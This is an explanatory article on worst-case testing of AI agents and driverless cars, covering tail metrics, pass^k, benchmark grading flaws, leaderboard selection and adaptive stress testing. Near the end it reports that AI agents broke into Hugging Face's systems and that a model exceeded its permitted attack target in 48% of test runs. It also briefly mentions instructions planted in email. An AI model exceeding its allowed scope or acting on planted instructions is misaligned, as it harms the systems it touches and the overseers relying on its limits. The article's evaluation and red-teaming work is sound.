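# Testing AI and autonomous systems for the worst case rather than the best

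## What separates best-case, average and worst-case performance?

Engineers do worst-case testing to learn how badly a machine or program can perform, and under which conditions, before people depend on it. They test driverless taxis, aircraft controls, language models (programs such as ChatGPT that write text in reply to text) and AI agents (language models that take actions through software tools over several steps). The same system can get very different scores depending on which of its results the tester counts, so best-case, average and worst-case performance need to be defined first.

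Best-case performance is the result a system reaches under favourable conditions, with the best settings, or in the best of several attempts. Average performance is the mean result over a set of cases meant to represent normal use. Worst-case performance is the poorest result within a stated set of conditions. The tail is the small share of cases with the worst outcomes. A tester who studies the tail looks at how bad those cases are as a group, not just at the single worst result.

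### A worst case needs a stated set of conditions

A worst case is defined only for a given set of conditions. For example, the longest distance a driverless car needs to stop from 50 km/h might be 15 metres if the conditions include only dry asphalt. The distance is longer if they include rain, several times longer if they include ice, and may have no limit if they include total brake failure.

Let s(c) be the score under condition c, and let C be the set of conditions. Worst-case performance is W(C) = min s(c), the lowest score over all c in C. Adding conditions to C can lower W(C) but never raise it, so two teams can compare their worst cases only if they used the same set. Nobody tests every condition in a large set, so the lowest score observed is usually higher than the true minimum. A team that runs ten trials will therefore tend to report a higher worst-case score than a team that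 runs a thousand on the same system.

In practice, engineers write down part of C as the system's operating conditions: the places, weather, loads, users and services they designed it for. For vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain. A car that performs well throughout its domain may still encounter snow that the domain excludes, and its behavior then has to be tested separately.

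### Faults, attackers and ordinary people

A stress test puts a system under conditions harder than normal use to see whether and how it fails. The difficulty can come from three sources, and which one it comes from matters.

Faults are unintended failures, such as a broken sensor, a dropped connection or a database error. Testers reproduce them through fault injection, deliberately making a component, connection or tool fail during a test. Engineers can often measure how frequently a part fails and use that rate to weigh the risk, but the calculation goes wrong when one event makes many units or safeguards fail at once (a common-cause failure).

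Attackers can choose the conditions a system faces. If one input in ten million makes the system fail, ordinary use will rarely trigger the failure, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. The past failure rate is then a poor guide to how often the system will fail under attack, so testers use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system misbehave as an attacker would.

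Ordinary people can cause trouble without meaning to. For example, a customer leaves out the order number, a passenger types the wrong street, or a manager changes her mind halfway through. This is the most common of the three cases in any service that deals with the public, and a system's score on clear instructions is weak evidence of how it will perform here.

The same failure can have different causes. An agent may refund the wrong order because the database returned an old record, because a fraudster planted an instruction in an email, or because the customer misread a digit. Each cause needs a different repair and a different test, but many tests cover only one cause. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Another language model plays the customer,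 with instructions to stay patient, keep to one goal and repeat information on request, so even the lowest score on Thinkingbox is a worst case only for cooperative customers.

Worst-case testing is much older than AI. Safety engineers have long loaded bridges, cranes and pressure vessels beyond their working limits before letting people use them. Software testers adopted the idea and run programs with more users, data or traffic than they were specified to handle. In 2009, US bank supervisors tested the country's 19 largest bank holding companies against a hypothetical recession, deeper than forecasters expected, to see which would run short of capital.

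### The measures

Best-case, average and worst-case performance can differ widely even across ten runs of one model on one task. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 collect records from a data service with several deliberate faults, and scored each run from 0 to 1. Six runs scored 1.00, three scored 0.81 and one scored 0.

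| Measure | In words | In symbols | The ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result | the highest score | max sᵢ | 1.00 |
| Mean | the sum of the scores divided by their number | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.84 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst fifth | the mean of the poorest 20% of runs | (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₘ₎) / m, with m = 0.2n | 0.41 |
| Minimum | the lowest score | min sᵢ | 0.00 |

To compute conditional value at risk (CVaR), the tester sorts the scores from lowest to highest, s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍ₙ₎, picks a share α, and averages the lowest m = αn of them. The result is the mean when α = 1 and the minimum when m = 1. Between these extremes, CVaR reflects how bad the tail is without depending entirely on one run.

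CVaR comes from finance, where it describes losses, so higher values are worse. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harm in the output of language models, uses it in that form. The value at risk at 95% is the smallest number x such that at least 95% of cases have a loss of x or less, and CVaR is the mean loss among cases with a loss of x or more, roughly the worst 5% of prompts. *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out that these measures assume a stable distribution of outcomes and known correlations. CVaR also describes only the tail of the sampled cases, so it doesn't reflect conditions missing from the sample, such as storms.

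### At least once, or every time

Many tests of AI agents score an attempt simply as success or failure, and then two further measures apply. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.9 and tries eight times, the probability that it fails every time is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million, so pass@8 is almost exactly 1. The probability that it succeeds every time is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so it is more likely than not to fail at least once.

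Which figure matters depends on the use. A high pass@k is a good measure for a programmer who can check each attempt automatically and discard the failures, but not for a firm that lets an agent issue refunds, because a failed attempt may already have changed a customer's account. Li and colleagues found that in many failed attempts on Thinkingbox, the agent made valid changes to the records and the attempt ended without any error message.

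Calculating pass^k or pass@k from an agent's average success rate assumes that its attempts are independent, which may not hold. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task has the same average, 0.9, as one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. The first agent's pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, is 0.43, and its pass@8, the chance that at least one succeeds, is nearly 1. The second agent scores 0.9 on both. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore recommend computing either measure for each task and then averaging. Putting the overall mean into the formula generally gives a different quantity.

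Best-case, average and worst-case performance can differ widely. On Thinkingbox, where each model attempted each task 20 times, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts. If that rate applied evenly to every task, its pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 attempts, would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. Li and colleagues measured 47.53%, so Opus 5 evidently solves nearly half of the tasks very dependably, and its failures are concentrated in the rest. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.93% every time, and it succeeded in 51.70% of attempts overall.

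An average can also hide differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.62% of attempts in retail and 8.30% in car insurance, both far from its overall mean of 32.09%. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 are statistically tied overall, at 66.50% and 65.36%, but Opus 5 scored 49.95% in its weakest field (hotel and travel bookings), while GPT-5.4 scored 54.60% in its weakest (support for a consulting firm's staff). A buyer who cares about the worst field might therefore prefer GPT-5.4, despite its slightly lower mean.

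Training can also change one measure without clearly changing another. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on similar tasks, and its mean rose from 51.70% to 60.78%. When Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions, they found no clear difference in pass@5 or pass@20, but the estimates of pass^k went up. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones. The observed success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, although many of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance.

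Two traps await anyone who estimates these numbers from a limited test. Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at a task. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 0.43, but that estimate is too high on average, because lucky streaks in the observed rate push p^k up by more than unlucky ones push it down. The unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs, chosen from the N observed ones, that contain only successes. With c successes in N runs,

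estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8 this comes to 0.35.

The other mistake is to treat repeated runs as if they were new tasks. Repeating a task improves the estimate for that task but gives no information about tasks outside the test. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of the mean score as (τ² + w) / M, where M is the number of tasks, τ² is the variance in difficulty between tasks, and w is the noise from the limited number of runs per task. More runs reduce w but not τ². In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct value. Milletarì and Kundu caution that this kind of analysis supports tests of robustness and failure severity but cannot replace them.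 They refer to a Princeton study that treats reliability as consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

### What a clean record rules out

A test often ends with no failures, but the true failure rate is rarely zero. A short calculation shows how large it could still be.

If the true failure rate is q, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for q gives q ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

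After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so a tester still can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials. For the same reason, showing that a driverless car is safe takes a very large number of test miles. An agent that succeeds in all 20 attempts at a Thinkingbox task could still fail that task about 14% of the time (with so few trials, the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/20). Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula for the standard error gives zero after an unbroken run of successes, even though such a run does not prove that the agent always succeeds.

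The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use, and stress testing often violates these assumptions. A thousand repetitions of ten easy tasks are not a thousand independent cases. The bound also gives no protection against an attacker who searches for an input that makes the system fail.

### An experiment in which the order changes

GPT-5's ten runs, one of which scored zero, belong to a larger experiment on a benchmark called ComtradeBench. The agent must download every page of a table of trade statistics from a mock data service, remove duplicate rows and subtotals, retry failed requests, and submit the cleaned records. Zhang and colleagues built faults into the service: duplicate rows, refusals after too many requests, server errors, pages whose contents shift, and, in one task, a mixture of faults. Eight models did each of five tasks ten times, for 50 runs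 per model. A seed number fixes the random choices in every run, so anyone can reproduce the same faults. The score, F1, combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of the correct records that the agent submitted; 1 is perfect.

| Model | Mean | Worst fifth of runs (CVaR) | Worst run | Runs scoring at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.869 | 0.824 | 80% |
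| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.720 | 0.000 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.799 | 0.787 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.320 | 0.000 | 48% |

(Zhang and colleagues state most of these values; the CVaR of Fable 5 and GPT-4o, and the last figure for Fable 5, follow by arithmetic from the scores they published for each run.)

GPT-5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 have nearly equal mean scores. Haiku leads by 0.079 on the worst fifth of runs, but GPT-5 leads on the share of runs that reach 0.9. On the mixed-fault task, Haiku scored 0.824 all ten times, while GPT-5 usually got a perfect score but failed completely once.

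The reversal is weak evidence because it depends on a single run. GPT-5's ten worst runs consist of nine scores of 0.80 and that one zero. If the failed run had scored 0.81, like three others on the same task, GPT-5's CVaR would have been about 0.80 and the two models would have tied again. GPT-5 collapsed once in 50 runs, a rate of 2%. Haiku had no collapses in 50 runs, but by the rule of three its true rate could be as high as 6%, so the experiment cannot establish that Haiku collapses less often. Haiku also ran at temperature 0, which minimizes random variation in its output, while GPT-5's provider does not let users set the temperature.

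The result for GPT-4o is much firmer. It ranks fifth of the eight models by mean and has a worst case of zero. On the task with duplicate rows, it scored 0 in six of ten runs and 1 in the other four. Zhang and colleagues repeated the task 30 times and read the transcripts. Every time, GPT-4o began by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1, and received an error wrongly labelled as retryable. In 14 runs it then tried page 1 and completed the task perfectly. In the other 16 it sent the same request between four and nine times, gave up, and submitted an empty file with a truthful note that it could not fetch the data. Studying the worst case exposed a specific, repairable defect that the mean of 0.805 would not have revealed.

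The original version of ComtradeBench showed none of these differences. In that version, the program around the model handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and the scorer checked the form of the result without comparing it with the correct records. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8. A file of invented records earned the same score as the right answer. A stress test of a model therefore has to make the model itself cope with the difficult conditions, and the score has to depend on whether it does. The repaired version also has limits. Two of the eight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored zero on everything because they never submitted usable records, which shows little about how they deal with faults. Five tasks of one clerical kind are also a narrow base for conclusions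 about agents in general.

A follow-up with three of the models shows that testers also need to choose the amount of stress carefully. Zhang and colleagues gave each agent a quota of requests and, in half of the runs, cut the quota midway. When the cut left no spare requests, the share of records retrieved by all three models fell by 0.046 to 0.087 compared with steady difficulty. A fixed script that always retried lost 0.096, more than any of the models. No sensible choice could have avoided the loss, so the result reflected the size of the quota. With four spare requests the loss almost vanished, because a wasted request no longer reduced the number of records an agent could retrieve. The agents' decisions affected the result only between those two settings.

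## Why do developers optimise and report favourable results?

A team that has run an agent ten times on each task can compute the mean, the worst fifth and the minimum from the same records, so reporting the worst results as well takes almost no extra work. Yet Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus note in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most papers on AI agents give one success rate from a single run of each task. Some of the reasons for this are statistical and affect honest teams too, while others come from what leaderboards, investors and customers reward.

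### Rare failures give a weak signal

Developers change a model many times while they build it, and after each change they need to know quickly whether it got better or worse. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, compare these checks to the small tests that programmers run after editing code. If a model's exam score drops 20 points after a training data change, the team knows something broke, whatever the score was before. Expert reviewers would judge the answers better, but they cost too much and take too long for continuous use, so teams mainly use them to check the automated scores. El Filali and Bedar argue this from engineering practice and did not survey developers.

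Developers usually get quick feedback from averages because improvements in average performance take far fewer runs to detect than reductions in rare failures. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate from 60% to 70%. Detecting the difference takes about 350 runs of each version, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection. Suppose another change halves the rate of a serious failure, such as deleting a customer's records, from one run in 1,000 to one in 2,000. By the same standard, detecting that improvement takes about 47,000 runs of each version. A team that runs each version only 350 times will more often than not see no such failure from either, and so will have no sign that the change helped.

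Training also favours average performance over the worst case, because the usual procedure adjusts a model to reduce its average error over a batch of examples. A failure that turns up once in a million examples is missing from nearly every batch, so training barely corrects it unless developers collect such cases on purpose.

Even the average score can vary each time a model is tested. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. The success rate from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. A developer who makes several passes and publishes the best one can therefore raise the reported score by a few points without improving the model.

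### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena (now called Arena), is a public leaderboard where this selection happens. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests held between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected their own sample of contests from January to March 2025 to identify anonymous models under test. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. A provider could see each variant's score and then release only the one it preferred.

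If a provider tests N variants whose scores vary around the same mean with standard deviation σ, the best score will exceed that mean by e(N) × σ on average. For normally distributed scores, e(N) is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. Testing more variants therefore raises the expected best score, but the size of the gain depends mostly on σ.

The two sides disagree widely about σ. Singh and colleagues' simulations give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. By the formula, these results imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27, so they cannot both describe the same spread. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5, and adds that the gain shrinks toward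 zero as new votes arrive.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on LMArena itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Identical models can indeed differ only by chance, but a provider that keeps the higher of two scores still benefits from that noise.

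Some of the differences between variants are real, and LMArena argues that helping providers find their best model is good. But the best model for Arena voters may not be the best for other uses. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to please human judges, and LMArena later said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to the live site.

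Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena denies favoring large companies and says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to every provider as far as its capacity allows. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the scores that providers don't publish.

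Only some of the rules have since changed. Arena's April 2026 policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants and receive the results privately. If Arena tested a model before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. The new votes correct a lucky score, but readers still cannot see how the unreleased variants performed, so they cannot tell whether the published model is typical of the provider's work.

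A leaderboard overstates its winner's ability even if nobody tests in private. When many models have similar ability, the one at the top has usually been lucky with the choice of tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect using the results of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranked the models again each time. They measured how far the winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeded its score on all 500, and scaled the excess down to allow for the larger full set.

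Xu and colleagues estimate that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in this benchmark's record in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To test their correction, they chose the winner on half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Adding tasks also helps, but halving the excess takes about four times as many.

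### Choosing the settings behind a score

A published score also depends on the computing budget, the number of attempts and the harness, the software that passes tasks to the model and tracks its work. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation used two harnesses to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

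The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the more helpful harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI used the 99.9% score in its launch announcement. Many news reports, including one by TNW, then compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

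OpenAI had a reasonable case for the more helpful harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness had understated GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings, which retain reasoning and condense long conversations, are part of OpenAI's interface for programmers, so the higher score may be closer to what a customer gets. It is still a best-case result, and it doesn't measure how Astra performs when the stored reasoning is lost halfway through a task.

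Favourable results are sometimes a by-product of careful measurement. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test computers can move coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. The operators of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, responded by running their tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, and then setting limits that do not affect the scores. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the benchmark no longer tests what an agent does when memory runs short.

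### Graders that accept the wrong result

Grading errors can raise a score without anyone intending it. A well-known example is in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. *τ-bench* grades each attempt by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

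In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. On these tasks, an agent that does nothing gets the same credit as one that understands the ticket rules and politely refuses.

Many working agents have scored below this idle one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 runs with different models or settings on 50 of the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, but at least seven of the runs scored under the idle agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%. An agent that takes a wrong action can fail a task that it would have passed by doing nothing, so the score does not separate passes due to skill from passes due to inaction.

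The problem goes well beyond τ-bench. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks and found flawed grading in seven, flawed tasks in seven, and flawed reporting of results in all ten. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no statistic for how well their graders agree beyond chance. He picked the papers to cover known kinds of problem, so the share for the whole field could be quite different.

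Benchmark errors can also lower scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) removed faulty tasks from the τ-bench airline set, and the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. Developers have more reason to report errors that lower their scores than errors that raise them. Over time this could push benchmarks toward higher scores, though these audits did not measure whether it does.

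### Paying for what can be measured

Rewards affect both what developers work on and what they report. Before a launch, investors and customers can see a benchmark score or a demonstration, but not a failure that will occur once in 100,000 uses.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer pays a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. For example, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more test practice and less of everything else.

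A small version of the model fits a developer. Let t₁ be its effort on capability, which benchmarks measure, and t₂ its effort on robustness, which outsiders can hardly measure. The developer earns a for each unit of capability and b for each unit of robustness, where b might come from professional pride or fear of lawsuits. Its cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂. If k is positive, the two kinds of work compete, because more effort on one makes effort on the other more expensive. For k between 0 and 1, and as long as neither effort comes out negative, the developer does best with

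t₁ = (a − kb) / (1 − k²) and t₂ = (b − ka) / (1 − k²).

Developers therefore put less effort into robustness when the reward for capability rises, even if the reward for robustness stays the same. In the table, k = 0.5 and b = 6, and users value a unit of robustness three times as much as a unit of capability.

| Reward for capability (a) | Effort on capability | Effort on robustness | Value to users |
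|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Measured capability triples and total effort rises by half, but users end up worse off. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better by weakening the bonus for the measurable task or by giving the two tasks to different people. A developer could do the second by paying a separate team to find failures, with no bonus tied to the benchmark score.

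The conclusion depends on k. If the same work improves both capability and robustness, k is negative and the effect reverses. With k = −0.5, doubling a from 6 to 12 raises effort on robustness from 12 to 16. Better reasoning might well reduce rare mistakes too, so the sign of k has to be determined from evidence outside the model.

Developers also have too little financial incentive to prevent failures when other people would pay for part of the damage. Suppose a failure would cost $1 million in total and has a 1% chance of happening each year. Preventing it would save $10,000 a year on average, but a developer that would pay only a fifth of the damage would save $2,000, so it has no financial reason to make a fix that costs $5,000 a year. After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, in which driverless taxis stalled in the streets, the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, reported three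 events in which driverless vehicles had directly affected the fire department's response. The city and people waiting for help bore the consequences.

How strongly developers respond to such incentives is still debated. According to the Straits Times column *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, the economist Joshua Gans says that AI companies have mostly tried to raise average performance. He compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some sturdy and some wobbly. A builder could strengthen all of them a little, but it might be better to fix the wobbliest, or at least mark them so people can avoid them. The column gives no figures on how companies divide their staff or computing budgets, which would be the direct evidence. Singh and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measured how selection inflates scores, not whether the rewards draw effort away from robustness.

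### Keeping failure data private

A company that collects its own failure data can decide whether to publish it. At a meeting with the California Public Utilities Commission on January 9, 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo declined to say how many of its vehicles had stalled in the blackout. Its representative cited trade secrets, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

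Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave the Commission the number in a public filing, reporting 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. Waymo cautioned that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, and said that more than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. In a footnote, Waymo described the disclosure as voluntary and maintained that the stoppage data in its quarterly reports is confidential. The public therefore got the figure for one well-known bad day, but not the regular data that would show how unusual that day was.

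In theory, competition should make companies disclose such data. Sanford Grossman and Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if buyers assume the worst about any seller who stays silent, the best seller will disclose, then the next best, and so on down to the worst. This works only if buyers know that the data exist and can trust what the seller publishes. Neither condition is well met here. San Francisco told the Commission that its own records could not fully show how driverless vehicles had affected emergency response, and it relied partly on Waymo's figures. Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many variants a provider tested and left unpublished.

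### What pushes the other way

Several forces do penalise developers for rare failures. Liability is the most direct, because an injured person can sue a company with enough money to pay. It works best when the harm is large and the cause is clear, as in a car crash. It works less well when a stalled taxi delays a thousand drivers by ten minutes each, because none of them has much reason to sue.

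Insurance turns a rare loss into a regular premium, so a safer company can save money every year. But an insurer needs a record of past losses to set the premium, and a new system has a short one. Common-cause failures also make premiums harder to set, because insurers rely on claims being independent, and one software fault can affect a whole fleet on the same day.

US law requires carmakers to recall vehicles with safety defects, which makes at least some failures public. Driverless taxi companies often fix these defects with a remote software update. That costs far less than replacing parts, so a recall may be a weaker deterrent than one for a mechanical defect.

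Losing a good reputation and the permit to operate can be much more expensive. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the full video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The rare failure, and the attempt to hide part of it, did more damage than good average performance could offset. Waymo's blackout did not have such consequences. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle.

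Buyers could also ask for evidence of reliability instead of a leaderboard position. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) describes interviews with eight computer science researchers, all of whom distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Colleagues' advice influenced their choice of models more. If business customers behave the same way, a high ranking is worth less than the competition for it suggests. However, eight researchers are too few to show that they do, and none of the eight was buying for a company.

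Developers do publish some unfavourable results. Anthropic's study of test computers gives reason to doubt small leads on coding benchmarks, including any that Anthropic might claim. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra is also the more capable model, so capability and restraint improved together here, contrary to what the multitask model predicts for competing tasks. But OpenAI designed the test itself after a public failure, and it published Sol's 48% when it announced Astra.

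## How can a simulator search for the worst case?

A simulator lets a developer study rare failures cheaply and without hurting anyone, but random simulation is a slow way to find them. If a driverless car fails on one trip in ten million, a tester who simulates ordinary trips at random needs an average of ten million trips to see one failure. Nearly all of those trips show only that the car can handle easy conditions.

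A simulator cannot try every possible trip. If a simulated pedestrian can do one of ten things at each time step, a 50-step trip can unfold in 10⁵⁰ ways. Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to decide which disturbances to try next. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) defines the method's goal as finding the most likely path to a failure.

### Setting up the search

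The system under test is the program whose failures the tester wants to find, such as the software that drives a car. The simulator runs this program and a model of its surroundings in small time steps. At each step a disturbance x enters the simulation, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a change in a pedestrian's speed. The tester uses expert judgement or data to assign each disturbance a probability p(x | s) in each state s. The tester also defines the set of failure states E, such as every state in which the car touches a pedestrian.

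A run that lasts T steps has disturbances x₀ to x_T₋₁ and ends in state s_T. The search has to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), subject to s_T ∈ E.

The probabilities matter because a failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no driving program could avoid that crash. An engineer learns more from the crashes that are likely to happen.

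Suppose a simulated car can hit a pedestrian in two ways. In the first, the camera cuts out and the pedestrian starts to run, each with probability 0.01. In the second, the sensors slightly misjudge the pedestrian's position four times in a row, each time with probability 0.2. If the disturbances are independent, the first failure has probability 0.01² = 0.0001 and the second has probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The second is therefore 16 times as likely, although each small error looks harmless and a person writing test cases by hand would probably think of the camera first.

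Learning algorithms work with rewards that add up over a run, so the search uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set out three cases, which in simplified form are:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run continues | ln p(x \| s) |
| The run ends in a failure | 0 |
| The run ends without a failure | −α − βd |

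Here α is a large penalty, d is how far the run came from failing, and β sets the weight of that distance. The four small errors score 4 × ln 0.2 = −6.4, and the camera failure with the running pedestrian scores 2 × ln 0.01 = −9.2, so the search ranks the errors higher. The penalty has to be large. If an uneventful trip scored −0.4 and α were only 5, the trip would total −5.4 and beat both crashes, and the search would return trips in which nothing happens. The distance term is optional, but it speeds up the search because it separates a near miss from a run in which the pedestrian never came close.

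Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the probability of the most likely failure path is also an upper bound on the probability of every other failure path. The bound applies only to single paths, so the total failure rate can be much higher. A million different paths with a probability of one in a billion each would add up to a failure rate of one in a thousand. The search can also get stuck on a path that is more likely than its neighbours but not the most likely overall, and then the bound is wrong even for single paths.

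### How the search learns

The search needs the simulator to support only three commands: reset, move forward one step, and report whether the run has ended. A tester can use it on software without seeing the code. Lee and colleagues received their aircraft software as a compiled program whose internal state they couldn't see. Their search chose the seed numbers that fix the simulator's random choices. By replaying the same seeds, the search can return to any earlier moment of a run and try something different.

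Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is one choice of disturbance. In each round, the algorithm starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward of earlier runs through the branch, n is the number of those runs, N is the number of visits to the point where the branch begins, and c is a constant. Q favours branches that led to failures or near misses, while the other term favours branches the search has rarely tried. When the algorithm reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new point, completes the run with random disturbances, and updates Q for every branch it used.

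There are so many possible seeds that the algorithm could keep trying new ones forever. Lee and colleagues therefore capped the number of seeds at each point at 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that point. This allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. The cap makes the algorithm revisit branches it has already tried, which improves its estimates of Q.

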